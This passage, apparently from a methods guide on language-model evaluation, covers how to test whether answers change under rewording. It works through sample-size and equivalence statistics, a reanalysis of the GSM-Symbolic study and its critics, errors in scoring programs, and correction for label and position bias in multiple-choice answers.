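where D is the share of questions whose results change between right and wrong, and δ is the net change in accuracy. With 26% of results changing, as in the paired example, it takes about 200 questions to detect a ten-point drop. The test with 100 questions therefore had no better than an even chance of finding one. Detecting a three-point drop would take about 2,270 questions, or 870 if only 10% of results change.

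Averaging several runs of each version makes smaller differences detectable. Wang calculates that on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the scores of a typical pair of models have to differ by about 11 points for the difference to be significant if the tester ignores the pairing. Using the pairing lowers this threshold to 8 points, and averaging as well lowers it to between 2 and 4.

A tester can also use the data to calculate the smallest effect the test could reliably have detected. Bellibatlu and colleagues did this for 87 combinations of judge and task. The estimated effect was below this minimum in 36 of them, and the researchers describe those results as "uninformative rather than null".

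To show that a change makes little difference, the tester needs an equivalence test. The tester first decides how large a difference would matter, for example 3 points in either direction. The tester then usually computes a 90% interval for the difference and considers the settings equivalent if the whole interval lies between −3 and +3. Suppose a model loses three answers and gains three in 100 questions. The estimated difference is zero, but the interval runs from −4 to +4, so the test does not establish equivalence. With 30 losses and 30 gains in 1,000 questions, the interval narrows to between −1.3 and +1.3, which is enough to establish equivalence.

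Answers can flip even when accuracies are equivalent, so a claim that the answers are stable needs an upper limit on the flip rate. Even if a tester sees no flips in 100 questions, the true rate could be as high as 3%, because at that rate a sample of 100 would contain no flips about 5% of the time.

### Estimating how far the model's preference moved

When two options are nearly tied, a tiny shift in their probabilities is enough to change the answer, so a flip does not show how far the probabilities moved. Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, partly because this can turn uncertain answers into certain ones and increase the differences between questions.

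Instead, the tester can sample each version several times and estimate the squared difference between the two true probabilities. Let X be 1 if the model chooses Omar in one version and 0 otherwise, and define Y the same way for the other version. The squared difference is then (E[X] − E[Y])². Squaring prevents shifts in opposite directions from cancelling out across questions.

The obvious estimate is the squared difference between the sample averages, (X̄ − Ȳ)². But it is too large on average, because random variation pushes the two averages apart even when the true probabilities are equal. With n independent samples of each version,

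E[(X̄ − Ȳ)²] = (E[X] − E[Y])² + Var(X̄ − Ȳ)

and

Var(X̄ − Ȳ) = (Var X + Var Y)/n.

The excess is therefore (Var X + Var Y)/n, and subtracting it gives an unbiased estimate:

(X̄ − Ȳ)² − (Var X + Var Y)/n.

The tester does not know the true variances but can estimate each one without bias by taking n samples of that version, where n is at least two, and dividing the sum of squared deviations from their mean by n − 1. Oesterheld uses this estimator to compare a model's ratings of reworded arguments.

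Suppose the model chooses Omar in 7 of 10 samples from one version and 4 of 10 from the other. The squared difference is 0.3² = 0.09. The estimated variances are 0.233 and 0.267, so the correction is 0.5/10 = 0.05, and subtracting it leaves an estimate of 0.04. That corresponds to a shift of 20 percentage points instead of the apparent 30.

The estimate can be negative. If the model chooses Omar five times out of ten in both versions, the estimate is −0.056, although a squared difference cannot be below zero. The tester should keep such values when averaging over questions, because replacing them with zero would bring back the upward bias.

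The same algebra explains why subtracting the noise floor can make a noisy model look stable. For a question with two possible answers, let p and q be the probabilities of choosing Omar in the two versions. The chance that the two versions disagree, minus the average chance that two runs of the same version disagree, is (p − q)². If the probability falls from 70% to 40%, the two versions disagree 54% of the time, while two runs of the same version disagree 45% of the time on average. A 30-point shift in the model's preference therefore adds only 9 points of disagreement, and a 10-point shift adds only 1.

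## A disputed case worked through: GSM-Symbolic

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), by a team mostly at Apple, is the best-known attempt to draw a conclusion about reasoning from altered school math problems. The team gave 25 models new versions of familiar problems and reported that accuracy fell, especially when a problem contained one irrelevant clause. They suggested that the models imitate solution steps from their training data instead of reasoning. Other researchers have since redone the statistics twice and rebuilt the irrelevant clauses twice, with mixed results.

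### The templates and the results

The study starts from GSM8K, a set of more than 8,000 school math problems that need only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. Because the set is public, a model may have seen the problems and their solutions in training. To get new problems of the same kind, the researchers turned 100 of the test questions into templates with blanks for names and numbers.

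In one of the originals, someone has 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 stacking rings, then buys a tube of bouncy balls, which brings the total to 62 toys. The tube held 62 − 31 − 8 − 9 = 14 balls. A program fills the blanks at random, subject to conditions such as the answer being a whole number. The researchers filled each template 50 times, producing 50 sets of 100 questions. They checked ten versions of each template by hand, and looked again at any question that fewer than two models answered correctly.

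Each prompt included eight solved examples, and every model wrote out its steps. All the models used greedy decoding except o1-mini and o1-preview, which did not allow it. The researchers also made harder sets by adding one or two clauses that change the answer. Another set, GSM-NoOp (for "no operation"), adds a clause that has no effect on the answer. In one GSM-NoOp problem, shortened here, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are a bit smaller than average. The correct answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

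| Model | Original 100 questions | New versions | Two relevant clauses added | Irrelevant clause added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 53.0% | 41.4% | 8.9% | 11.2% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0% | 82.1% | 44.8% | 22.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | 87.0% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 74.0% | 74.6% | 28.3% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.0% | 91.7% | 72.4% | 54.1% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
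| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

The study became famous for accuracy drops of "up to 65%" when an irrelevant clause was added to the problems. That figure is in percentage points and is for Phi-3-mini, which scored 83.7% on the full GSM8K test and 18.0% on GSM-NoOp.

The changes in the second column are much smaller. Mirzadeh and colleagues write that all models did worse on the new versions, but in their results three of the 25 did better, and GPT-4o lost only 0.1 points. They also tried changing only the names or only the numbers, and of these only the name change is content-free. Average accuracy stayed close to the original score with new names and fell further with new numbers.

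### Is the variation more than chance?

Each model's score varied from one set of 100 questions to the next. Gemma 2 9B scored more than 12 points higher on its best set than on its worst, and for Phi-3.5-mini the gap was about 15 points. Mirzadeh and colleagues considered this a sign of fragile reasoning, because only names and numbers differed between the sets.

Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025) replied in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* that a spread of this size is to be expected. If each set is a random draw of 100 versions, Gemma's scores would have a binomial standard deviation of 4.1 points at 79.1% accuracy, and the best and worst of 50 such sets would differ by about 18 points on average, which is more than the observed gap.

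The published standard deviations are below the binomial prediction for all 25 models. This is because the sets share the same 100 templates, which reduces noise much as reusing questions does.

But the binomial prediction doesn't show that a model treats all versions of a problem alike. Under greedy decoding, the chance element lies in which names and numbers the program happens to draw, and the spread exists because some draws trip the model up. The published figures even allow an estimate of how often this happens. Let p(t) be the share of template t's versions that the model gets right. If the program draws the versions independently, the variance of a set's score is

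Σ p(t)(1 − p(t)) / 100².

Two random versions of template t get different marks with probability 2p(t)(1 − p(t)). The average of this probability over the templates is therefore 200 times the variance. For Gemma, this average is 200 × 0.0299², or about 18%.

| Model | Observed standard deviation | Binomial prediction | Two versions of a problem get different marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 3.6 points | 4.9 points | 25% |
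| Phi-3.5-mini | 3.4 points | 3.8 points | 23% |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | 3.0 points | 4.1 points | 18% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 2.9 points | 4.4 points | 17% |
| GPT-4o | 1.9 points | 2.2 points | 7% |
| o1-preview | 1.8 points | 2.6 points | 7% |

For o1-preview, which does not decode greedily, part of the 7% is the noise floor.

Mirzadeh and colleagues replied in an appendix to a later version of their paper that an ideal reasoner would solve every version of a problem it understands and no version of one it doesn't. Their example is a student taking a 20-question test who can do the ten school-level questions but none of the ten harder ones. The student scores 10 every time, whereas a binomial model with a 50% chance of success on each question would predict a variance of 5. They add that Gemma 2 9B sometimes solves a question but fails it when only the names are changed. Arithmetic cannot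 explain those failures, because the numbers are the same.

The last column of the table supports Mirzadeh and colleagues on this point, since their ideal reasoner would have 0% there. But the ideal is very strict. They accept that people also make mistakes, but say that a person's results on such simple problems would vary extremely little. They tested no people, so nobody knows what a careful twelve-year-old would score in that column. A model that plans every solution correctly but sometimes miscalculates would also miss the ideal on versions with new numbers.

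A similar dispute concerns the harder sets, where the spread grows with each added clause. Mirzadeh and colleagues took this as a sign that pattern matching was getting harder. Ivanova and colleagues pointed out that binomial variation grows anyway as accuracy falls towards 50%. That explains much of the increase but perhaps not all of it. With two extra clauses, Gemma's accuracy was 41.8%, with a standard deviation of 6.0 points. Binomial variation alone would give 4.9 points if these sets also had 100 questions each.

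### Did average accuracy fall?

Mirzadeh and colleagues tested whether the new versions are harder for the models than the originals, which is a separate question from whether scores vary. They compared the 50 scores on new versions with the score on the originals, and found a significant difference for nearly every model they tested this way. However, they treated the original score as exact, although it comes from a single set of 100 questions. Gemma's average over the 50 new sets was 7.9 points below its original score, which is 19 times the average's standard error of 0.4 points. But scores on single sets have a standard deviation of about 3 points, so the original score was 2.6 standard deviations above the average. For Phi-3.5-mini, it was 1.7 standard deviations above.

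Ivanova and colleagues treated both scores as uncertain. At the 5% level, three of the 25 models did significantly worse on the new versions (Gemma 7B, Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 and Phi-2), one did significantly better (Llama 3 8B), and the other 21 showed no significant difference. The researchers had no results for individual questions, so they could not match originals with new versions made from the same templates, and their test was less sensitive than a paired test. They also looked for a general trend, using one model from each of seven families. The two-sided p-value was 0.047 with the largest model of each family and 0.078 with the smallest, which they call weak evidence of a fall in scores.

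In the reply, Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that their results are not significant under these assumptions, but they reject the assumptions and doubt that extensive statistical testing adds much to the paper's main point. Their appeal to an ideal reasoner doesn't remove the need for a test, because real models' scores vary between versions of the questions, and the score on the original set can be high or low by chance.

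Two of the four significant results probably come from an error in the published scores. The base and instruction-tuned versions of a model normally perform differently, but for five Gemma and Llama pairs the study reports the same GSM-Symbolic accuracy and standard deviation for both versions. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) reran the models in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*.

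| Pair | Published accuracy, both versions | Rerun, base | Rerun, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 8.2% | 12.0% | 7.5% |
| Gemma 7B | 25.6% | 47.7% | 22.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 40.1% | 20.9% | 41.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 79.1% | 61.1% | 82.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 74.6% | 47.4% | 69.9% |

In every pair, the published figure is close to the instruction-tuned model's score in the rerun and further, usually much further, from the base model's. Most likely, the base models' rows contain the instruction-tuned models' scores. Długosz and colleagues instead attribute the differences to changed model files and small details of the prompt. If the rows are wrong, Gemma 7B's apparent drop from 50.0% to 25.6% didn't happen (in the rerun it went from 48.0% to 47.7%), and neither did Llama 3 8B's apparent improvement.

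The rerun covered 20 of the 25 models, all with public weights. Długosz and colleagues had the result for every question, so they could fit a mixed model and compute p-values by resampling whole templates. Eight models changed significantly at the 5% level, all for the worse. The paper's summary reports these eight, but its appendix also applies the Holm correction for testing 20 models, after which only Phi-2's change is significant. Phi-2's accuracy fell by 20.3 points, from 60.0% to 39.7%. The smallest corrected p-value among the other models is 0.25.

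The other 19 models may still have been affected. Accuracy fell in 19 of the 20 models, by 5.3 points on average over all 20. With only 100 originals, a fall in a single model had to reach about 7 points to be distinguishable from chance. Generating more new versions would hardly help, because most of the uncertainty is in the score on the originals. But the 19 falls are not independent evidence, because all the models answered the same 100 originals. If those happened to be easier than the new versions, nearly every model would do worse on the new ones.

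### Larger numbers

There is good evidence that the new versions were harder. In the toy problem, the program draws the total from 100 to 500 and the answer from 85 to 200. These values were 62 and 14 in the original question, so the template cannot reproduce it. Ivanova and colleagues measured how well two models add numbers of different lengths, and used the results to estimate how often each would get all three sums in this problem right. For Phi-3.5-mini, the estimate was 82.1% with the published ranges and 86.6% with ranges close to the original values. That 4.5-point difference is close to the model's overall fall of 5.9 points. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, the difference was only 0.8 points, and the calculation covers a single template.

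Mirzadeh and colleagues had considered this possibility and thought it unlikely to matter, because the models add and subtract numbers of up to four digits almost perfectly. They checked the calculations in Gemma 2 9B's written solutions and found 98.9% of them correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on the new versions. But errors accumulate over a solution with several calculations. If there are four, all of them would be right 95.7% of the time at the GSM8K rate and 93.4% at the rate for the new versions, which would account for about 2 of the 8 points the model lost.

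Długosz and colleagues compared all the whole numbers in the two sets of questions and found a clear shift towards larger numbers in the new set. One of the new problems about toys has 71 blocks, 47 stuffed animals, 30 rings and 238 toys in total. Mistral 7B Instruct added the first three numbers to get 158 instead of 148, subtracted the wrong way round, and wrote that the problem contained an error.

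To measure the effect, they gave each question a number load, the sum of the base-10 logarithms of its whole numbers. The load is about 5.1 for the original toy problem and 7.4 for the new one. They then added this load to the mixed model for the eight language models with significant falls. An odds ratio of 0.5 in the table means that the odds of a right answer on a new version were half those on the original.

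| Model | Fall in accuracy | Odds ratio | Odds ratio at equal number load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 20.3 points | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | 8.5 points | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| Gemma 7B Instruct | 8.2 points | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 7.9 points | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 7.6 points | 0.33 | 0.59 |
| Llama 3 8B | 7.6 points | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| Gemma 2B | 7.0 points | 0.42 | 0.49 |
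| Mathstral 7B | 6.9 points | 0.47 | 0.49 |

After this adjustment, the fall was no longer significant in four of the eight models: Mistral, Gemma 7B Instruct, Phi-3.5-mini and Gemma 2B. Number size mattered less than that count suggests. Gemma 2B's odds ratio rose only from 0.42 to 0.49, but that raised its p-value from 0.03 to 0.08. Larger numbers explain about half of the fall in Phi-3.5-mini, less in the other three, and none in Gemma 2 9B or Llama 3 8B.

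### Different models, different failures

Długosz and colleagues also changed the eight solved examples in the prompt. Some new prompts reworded the solutions or laid them out under headings for what is given and what to find. Others had the model write a short Python program so the computer did the arithmetic. The table gives accuracy on the originals, then on the new versions.

| Model | Standard prompt | Text with headings | Short program |
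|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 60.0%, 39.7% | 63.0%, 46.0% | 63.0%, 66.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 69.0%, 61.1% | 72.0%, 71.2% | 68.0%, 65.8% |
| Gemma 2B | 19.0%, 12.0% | 12.0%, 14.5% | 14.0%, 13.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 55.0%, 47.4% | 16.0%, 13.2% | 48.0%, 55.1% |

Phi-2's score no longer fell on the new versions when it wrote programs, so Długosz and colleagues attribute the fall to weak arithmetic. The results fit that explanation better than memorisation. If Phi-2 had memorised solutions to the original questions, an unfamiliar format should have lowered its score on them, but that score held steady while the score on the new versions rose by 27 points. Part of the rise may have another cause, since Phi-2 left many questions unanswered only under the standard prompt.

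For Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral, the size of the numbers explained little of the drop in accuracy, which was significant only with the standard prompt. Długosz and colleagues see no explanation except patterns learned in training. But Gemma 2 9B solved 71.2% of the new versions when the examples in the prompt had headings, 10 points more than without them, so it could solve many of the problems it had failed.

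The other two explanations are more speculative. The researchers suggest that headings help Gemma 2B keep track of which number belongs to which object. But its fall disappeared partly because its score on the original questions dropped from 19% to 12%, which left little room to fall further. Llama 3 8B often returned an empty answer when the examples had an unfamiliar layout. The researchers compare this to a person failing at two tasks at once.

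They acknowledge that these explanations are guesses based on the models' behaviour, and that only examining the models' internals could confirm them. When accuracy falls under only one prompt, they cannot tell whether the model is relying on learned patterns or is sensitive to format. Their measure of number load does not account for fractions, decimals or carrying. They tested only models with under 30 billion parameters, all of them old by 2026, and did not try to settle how far school maths problems measure reasoning.

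### The irrelevant clauses

Ivanova and colleagues found that all 25 models did significantly worse on GSM-NoOp than on the original problems, and this statistical result is not in dispute. Whether the added clauses were really irrelevant still needs checking.

Some published examples show clear errors. In one, a shopper wants to know what to pay now, and the problem includes the fact that prices were 10% lower last year. The bill is $291, but o1-preview took off 10% and answered $261.90. Another example is much less clear. Someone buys 10 loaves at $9 and 10 muffins at $3, and the question is how much more the loaves cost "if we plan to donate" three loaves and two muffins. The intended answer is $60, since the donation doesn't change the prices. Both o1 models counted only the food left after the donation and answered $39. A person might do the same, because a condition introduced by "if"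 normally matters to the question.

Apple never released the clauses, so a 2026 repeat of the test needed new ones. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a clause for each of 1,000 new versions, and 945 were usable. Across all 945, accuracy fell about as steeply as in the original study. GPT-5.5 then judged whether a sensible solver might take each clause into account, and found only 117 (12.4%) irrelevant. On those 117, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 lost between 0 and 2 points, which could be due to chance. GPT-4o's result is the most informative because the repeat used the version that was current when the original study appeared. GPT-4o lost 32 points in that study, so progress in the models cannot explain the difference.

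The filter is the weak point. When Claude Opus was the judge instead, it passed 36% of the clauses, and the two judges agreed poorly (kappa 0.32). The filter rejected a remark that bags had held 8 kilos each "last season", but passed one about unpaid days off in an earlier month, although both concern a period that the question doesn't ask about. The filtering may also be circular, because a language model that tends to use a clause may also judge it ambiguous, and the filter would then remove the questions on which models fail. The 117 questions are enough to rule out a loss of 30 points, but not a loss of a few points.

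Qu and Gomes (2026), in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, rebuilt the set differently and still found large drops in accuracy. Claude Opus 4.7 proposed three clauses for each template, and the researchers picked one that did not affect the answer but was plausible enough to distract. They also wrote neutral clauses of the same length, some with the same numbers as the distracting clause and some with no numbers. The table shows the drop in accuracy, in points, for each kind of clause.

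| Model | Neutral clause, no numbers | Neutral clause, same numbers | Distracting clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.0 | 5.2 | 17.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.3 | 7.6 | 30.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.5 | 2.1 | 15.6 |

Extra length barely changed accuracy, and an extra number lowered it somewhat. Most of the drop came from the information in the clause about that number.

The two rebuilt sets differ so much partly because Qu and Gomes kept clauses that were likely to mislead, while the 2026 repetition kept those that a model easily dismissed. Neither team had people solve the altered problems, which would be the best way to find clauses that are distracting but clearly irrelevant.

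Qu and Gomes also looked inside Llama 3.3 70B. They found that the distracting clause interfered with the middle layers, where the model selects which operations to carry out. When they doubled the output of 134 components in those layers, the model solved 51% of the problems it had failed, compared with 19% when they doubled the output of a similar number of randomly chosen components elsewhere. They conclude that one stage of the model's reasoning fails, rather than its reasoning as a whole.

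Mirzadeh and colleagues thought the weakness would be hard to train away, because solved examples containing irrelevant clauses had not helped the models they tried. Later evidence is more encouraging. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) generated problems for *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* in which they controlled where the distracting material went. This material worsened both the models' choice of steps and their arithmetic, but training on strongly distracting problems improved results, including on kinds of problem not covered in training.

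### Which of the original claims stand

The study's warning against relying on one fixed set of questions is sound. A score on 100 questions can easily differ by 3 points from the model's average on new versions of those questions, and solutions seen in training may also inflate it. Templates are a good way to deal with both problems if their number ranges match those of the original questions.

The claim that new names and numbers lower accuracy holds only in a weaker form. Small open models from 2023 and 2024 tended to lose a few points, partly because the numbers were larger, and only Phi-2's drop is beyond reasonable doubt. For larger models, the effect depends on how much of a problem changes. *GSM-SEM* (2026) reports that five large models, including GPT-4.1 and Grok 3, lost 1% to 5% on GSM8K questions with rewritten people, objects and facts when the questions were unfiltered, and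 12% to 14% under the strictest filter. Those rewrites alter the content of a problem, so they don't test consistency in the strict sense.

Many models of the time also calculated with details they should have ignored, as o1-mini did with the small kiwis. It is unknown how often they did so when the detail was clearly irrelevant, because the original clauses are unavailable and the two replacements give conflicting results.

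The GSM-Symbolic results do not show that the models cannot reason. Mirzadeh and colleagues define logical reasoning as taking logical steps towards a novel goal, which makes new versions of the problems a fairer test of it than the originals. GPT-4o got 94.9% of the new versions right, and o1-preview got 94.0% right even when the problems had two extra clauses that changed the calculation. A model that had only memorised GSM8K would have failed most of these. They also allow for a broader kind of pattern matching, in which a model finds abstract solution steps in its training data and adapts them to the new problem. But a model that does this well would also get new versions right, so we cannot tell from a model's score, high or low, whether it is reasoning or matching patterns in this way.

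## Finding out why the answer changed

A changed answer can have several causes, some unrelated to how the model handled the question. An error in the scoring program is the easiest to rule out, because the tester only has to reread existing replies. The next cause to check is run-to-run variation, which the tester can measure by repeating the same prompt. The remaining causes, in order, are a habit of choosing certain labels or positions, near ties between two answers, and mistakes in the reasoning. A tester who skips the early checks may search inside the model for the cause of a change that the scoring program created.

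### Errors in the scoring program

Suppose a model replies "B" to version 1 of the height question and "The second tallest is Omar" to version 2. Both replies are right, but a program that accepts only single letters marks the second one wrong. Changing a prompt often changes the form of the reply, so a strict scoring rule can make a model look inconsistent even when its answer hasn't changed.

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported sensitivity to prompts arises in this way. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, with 12 prompt templates for each. On the multiple-choice benchmarks, the templates differed in their instructions, option markers and requested reply format. They scored four open models in two ways. The traditional method compares the probabilities the model gives to the options. In the other method, the model writes a reply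 and a second model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, judges whether the reply matches the right answer.

On ARC-Challenge, a school science exam, the standard deviation of Gemma 2 9B's accuracy across the templates was 28 percentage points with the traditional method and 0.5 with the judge. The ranking of the four models also became much steadier, with the average correlation between templates rising from 0.30 to 0.92.

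This comparison changes both the scoring method and what it scores, because the judge read written replies while the traditional method used probabilities. Some templates asked for a whole sentence with the letter at the end, which may not suit a method that compares the options' probabilities. On MATH, a set of competition problems, both methods used written replies, and a program that recognises equivalent expressions gave results about as steady as the judge's. A careful program can therefore also score written replies consistently.

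Even with careful scoring, many answers in Hua and colleagues' data switched between right and wrong when the template changed. They had people mark one model's replies to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. The table gives the share of questions the model got always right or always wrong.

| Benchmark | Model | Same mark under all 12 templates |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | Gemma 2 9B | 86% |
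| OpenbookQA (elementary science) | Gemma 2 9B | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond | Gemma 2 9B | 52% |
| NarrativeQA (questions about stories) | GPT-4.1 mini | 66% |
| MATH | GPT-4.1 mini | 68% |
| SimpleQA | GPT-4.1 mini | 88% |

On GPQA Diamond, Gemma was right under some templates and wrong under others on 48% of the questions. Scoring errors cannot explain this, because people marked the replies. Even on ARC-Challenge, where its average accuracy barely moved, its mark changed on 14% of the questions. Hua and colleagues nevertheless take the figures in the table as further evidence that templates have little effect on correctness. The highest figure, GPT-4.1 mini's on SimpleQA, is less impressive than it looks, because most of the questions with a constant mark were probably ones the model always got wrong. Faghih and colleagues measured its accuracy on SimpleQA at only 15.7%.

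A tester can isolate the effect of scoring by applying different scoring rules to the same stored replies. Hasan and Lwowski (2026) did this in *Same Outputs, Different Scores* with five open models that answer questions about images, using the official scoring programs of eight benchmarks. One benchmark, MMAD, asks whether an industrial part is defective. When a model replied "The object is a nail", the official program chose the option with the most similar spelling, "Yes", and marked the reply correct.

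When the researchers instead marked unreadable replies wrong, Llama 3.2 11B's accuracy on MMAD fell from 74.1% to 52.2%, while accuracy did not change for the three models that always gave a clear letter. On ScienceQA, the official program accepted "The answer is B." but not "The answer is (B)." Accepting both raised the same Llama model's accuracy from 44.8% to 74.3%.

When a model reasons before answering, the scoring program can record the wrong letter. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking gave a readable answer to every MMAD question, but its accuracy was 68.9% when the program took the first option letter in the reply and 78.4% when it took the last. The model often restated the options while reasoning, so the first letter was not always its answer. In a consistency test, a program that takes the first letter from a restated list would often record A, and the tester could mistake this for label bias.

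The usual sign of a scoring problem is that unreadable replies are more common in one version than in another. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026) describes a sensible procedure in which a program looks for six common forms of answer and sends only the replies it cannot read to a judge model. If the judge cannot identify an answer either, the reply is left out of the accuracy figure. Each result is labelled with the method that produced it. A consistency test also needs to exclude a question from the comparison in every version if the reply to any version is unreadable, and the tester should report how many questions this removes.

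Judge models need checking too, because their errors can be mostly too strict or mostly too lenient. *RUMBA* (2026), a Russian benchmark, compared two judges. Of the errors that affected whether an answer counted as right, 64% of one judge's were too strict and 77% of the other's were too lenient. A lenient judge can hide a flip by accepting two different answers as correct.

For a hand check, Hasan and Lwowski gave readers the question, the options and the model's reply. They withheld the right answer, which kept it from influencing how the readers interpreted unclear replies. The readers recorded which option the model had chosen, or that it had chosen none or several. A judge model following the same instructions agreed with the human label on 127 of 130 replies. Hasan and Lwowski estimate that such a hand check takes about one person-day per benchmark.

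### Removing a preference for certain labels

Once the scores are sound and the flips exceed the noise floor, the tester can look for a bias toward certain labels or positions. The clearest sign is that accuracy depends on where the right answers are. *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) tested 20 models that are now very old. Llama 30B scored 53.1% on MMLU with the options in their original order, 68.2% with every right answer at A and 41.2% with every right answer at D.

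They also developed a way to estimate this preference and remove it. The method treats the probability of each label as the product of two parts:

P(label i) ∝ prior(i) × belief(option shown at i).

The prior is the model's preference for the label regardless of the option's content, and the belief is its confidence in that content. The symbol ∝ means that the products must still be scaled to add up to 1. The procedure has five steps.

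1. Take a small sample of the questions, for example 5%, and show each one in all its cyclic shifts.
2. For each label, average the logarithm of its probability over the shifts.
3. Turn these averages back into probabilities that add up to 1. They are the label priors for that question.
4. Average the priors over the sample.
5. Show every other question once, in its original order. Divide each label's probability by its prior, and choose the label with the highest result.

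The second step works because every option appears once at every label. With n options,

average log P(label i) = log prior(i) + (1/n) × Σ log belief(option j) + constant.

The sum covers all the options, so it is the same for every label. Any difference between the labels' averages must therefore come from the prior, and the tester can measure that difference without knowing the right answers.

Suppose a model's beliefs about the height question are 45% for Omar, 30% for Lena, 15% for Ruth and 10% for Paul, and its prior is 40% for A and 20% for each other label. Multiplying the two and rescaling gives these probabilities.

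| Shift | A | B | C | D | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Lena 46.2% | Omar 34.6% | Ruth 11.5% | Paul 7.7% | Lena |
| 1 | Paul 18.2% | Lena 27.3% | Omar 40.9% | Ruth 13.6% | Omar |
| 2 | Ruth 26.1% | Paul 8.7% | Lena 26.1% | Omar 39.1% | Omar |
| 3 | Omar 62.1% | Ruth 10.3% | Paul 6.9% | Lena 20.7% | Omar |

The model would choose Omar if it had no preference for A, but it chooses Lena in shift 0 because she is at A. Averaging the logarithms down each column and converting back gives 34.2% for A and 17.1% for each of the others. Rescaling these to add up to 100% gives 40%, 20%, 20% and 20%, which is the prior the example started with. Dividing the first row by this prior and rescaling gives Lena 30% and Omar 45%, so the corrected choice is Omar.

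On real questions the recovery is only approximate, because the method assumes that the order of the options does not affect the model's beliefs about them. Steps 4 and 5 also assume that the preference is similar across questions. Zheng and colleagues found that priors estimated on one subject worked reasonably well on others, although accuracy could fall slightly when the subjects were very different. The tester also needs the label probabilities. GPT-3.5 Turbo did not provide them, so the researchers estimated them from 100 sampled answers.

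### Is it the label or the position?

The estimated prior combines label bias and position bias, so dividing by it reduces both but does not show which one the model has. To separate them, Zheng and colleagues shuffled the labels in one test and removed them in another. They measured how much GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy on MMLU varied with the label of the right answer. The standard deviation was 5.5 points in the ordinary format, 5.1 with shuffled labels and 1.0 with no labels, so they concluded that label bias was the main cause.

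Removing the labels also made the model write out its whole answer, so two things changed at once, as in the ABCD protocol. The result also does not hold for every model and task. Ovcharov showed models the options of legal exam questions without the questions, and found that the bias depended mainly on an option's position and less on its label. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the last option 45.0% of the time and the first 7.7%. Its accuracy was 12.2% when the right answer was at A and 65.0% when it was at D.

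Newer models usually show less of this bias on complete questions in English. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) put every right answer at A, then at B, then C, then D. The table shows the gap in accuracy, in points, between the best and worst placements on MMLU and on a Chinese translation of it. All the models ran with their built-in reasoning modes off.

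| Model | English, direct answer | English, step by step | Chinese, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 15.3 | 5.1 | 19.5 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.8 | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 20.8 |

The Chinese test used 1,425 questions, so chance would produce an average gap of at most about 2 points. GPT-5.2's gap of 20.8 points is too large to be chance, but it may not be position bias. The scoring program counted a reply as correct only if it exactly matched the right label, so a tester would first check how many Chinese replies it scored incorrectly.

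Solved examples in the prompt can also create a bias. When Qwen3 1.7B was given five of them and answered directly, its gap in English grew from 15.3 to 56.9 points. Li and colleagues point out that the right answers in such examples may fall under some labels more often than others.

Asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced the gap for most of the models in English, but it does not always help. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) estimated position bias in models' economic choices. Of four small models, three became much more biased when they explained their reasoning first, and the bias of the fourth, Qwen3 8B, grew and changed direction. When a choice is a matter of preference, reasoning may not turn up a fact that settles it.

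Even a perfect estimate of the label prior would not remove every effect of option order. *Consider, Then Choose* tested two open models on five sets of questions. Shuffling the options changed 18.6% of the models' ordinary answers and 9.3% of the answers averaged over all cyclic shifts of the options.

Another of their experiments, on questions with 20 options, suggests why. The researchers kept the three leading options in the same places, with the same letters, and shuffled only the other 17. This changed 15.3% of Qwen3 8B's answers, almost as many as the 17.8% that changed when they shuffled the whole list. A fixed preference for certain letters or places can hardly explain this, because the leading options' letters and places didn't change, and the model gave the other options very little probability when it scored each option alone. The order of the unlikely options must have affected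 how the model compared the likely ones.

### Near ties

When Zheng and colleagues corrected for the label prior, most of the answers that changed were ones the model had given with low confidence. The new answer was usually one of the model's original top two. We would expect both results if a small bias determines the answer only when the model rates its top options almost equally.

A simple calculation shows how this works. Let the content margin m be the logarithm of the model's belief in the right answer divided by its belief in the nearest rival. The margin is positive if the model favours the right answer on content alone, and negative if it favours the rival. Now let label bias add 0.5 to the margin when the right answer has the favoured label, and subtract 0.5 when the rival has it. The model chooses the right answer if the total is above zero, so its two choices are

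right if m + 0.5 > 0, and right if m − 0.5 > 0.

The choices differ only when m lies between −0.5 and 0.5. A bias of this size is fairly mild. If the model were otherwise undecided, the bias would raise the probability of the favoured option from 50% to 62%.

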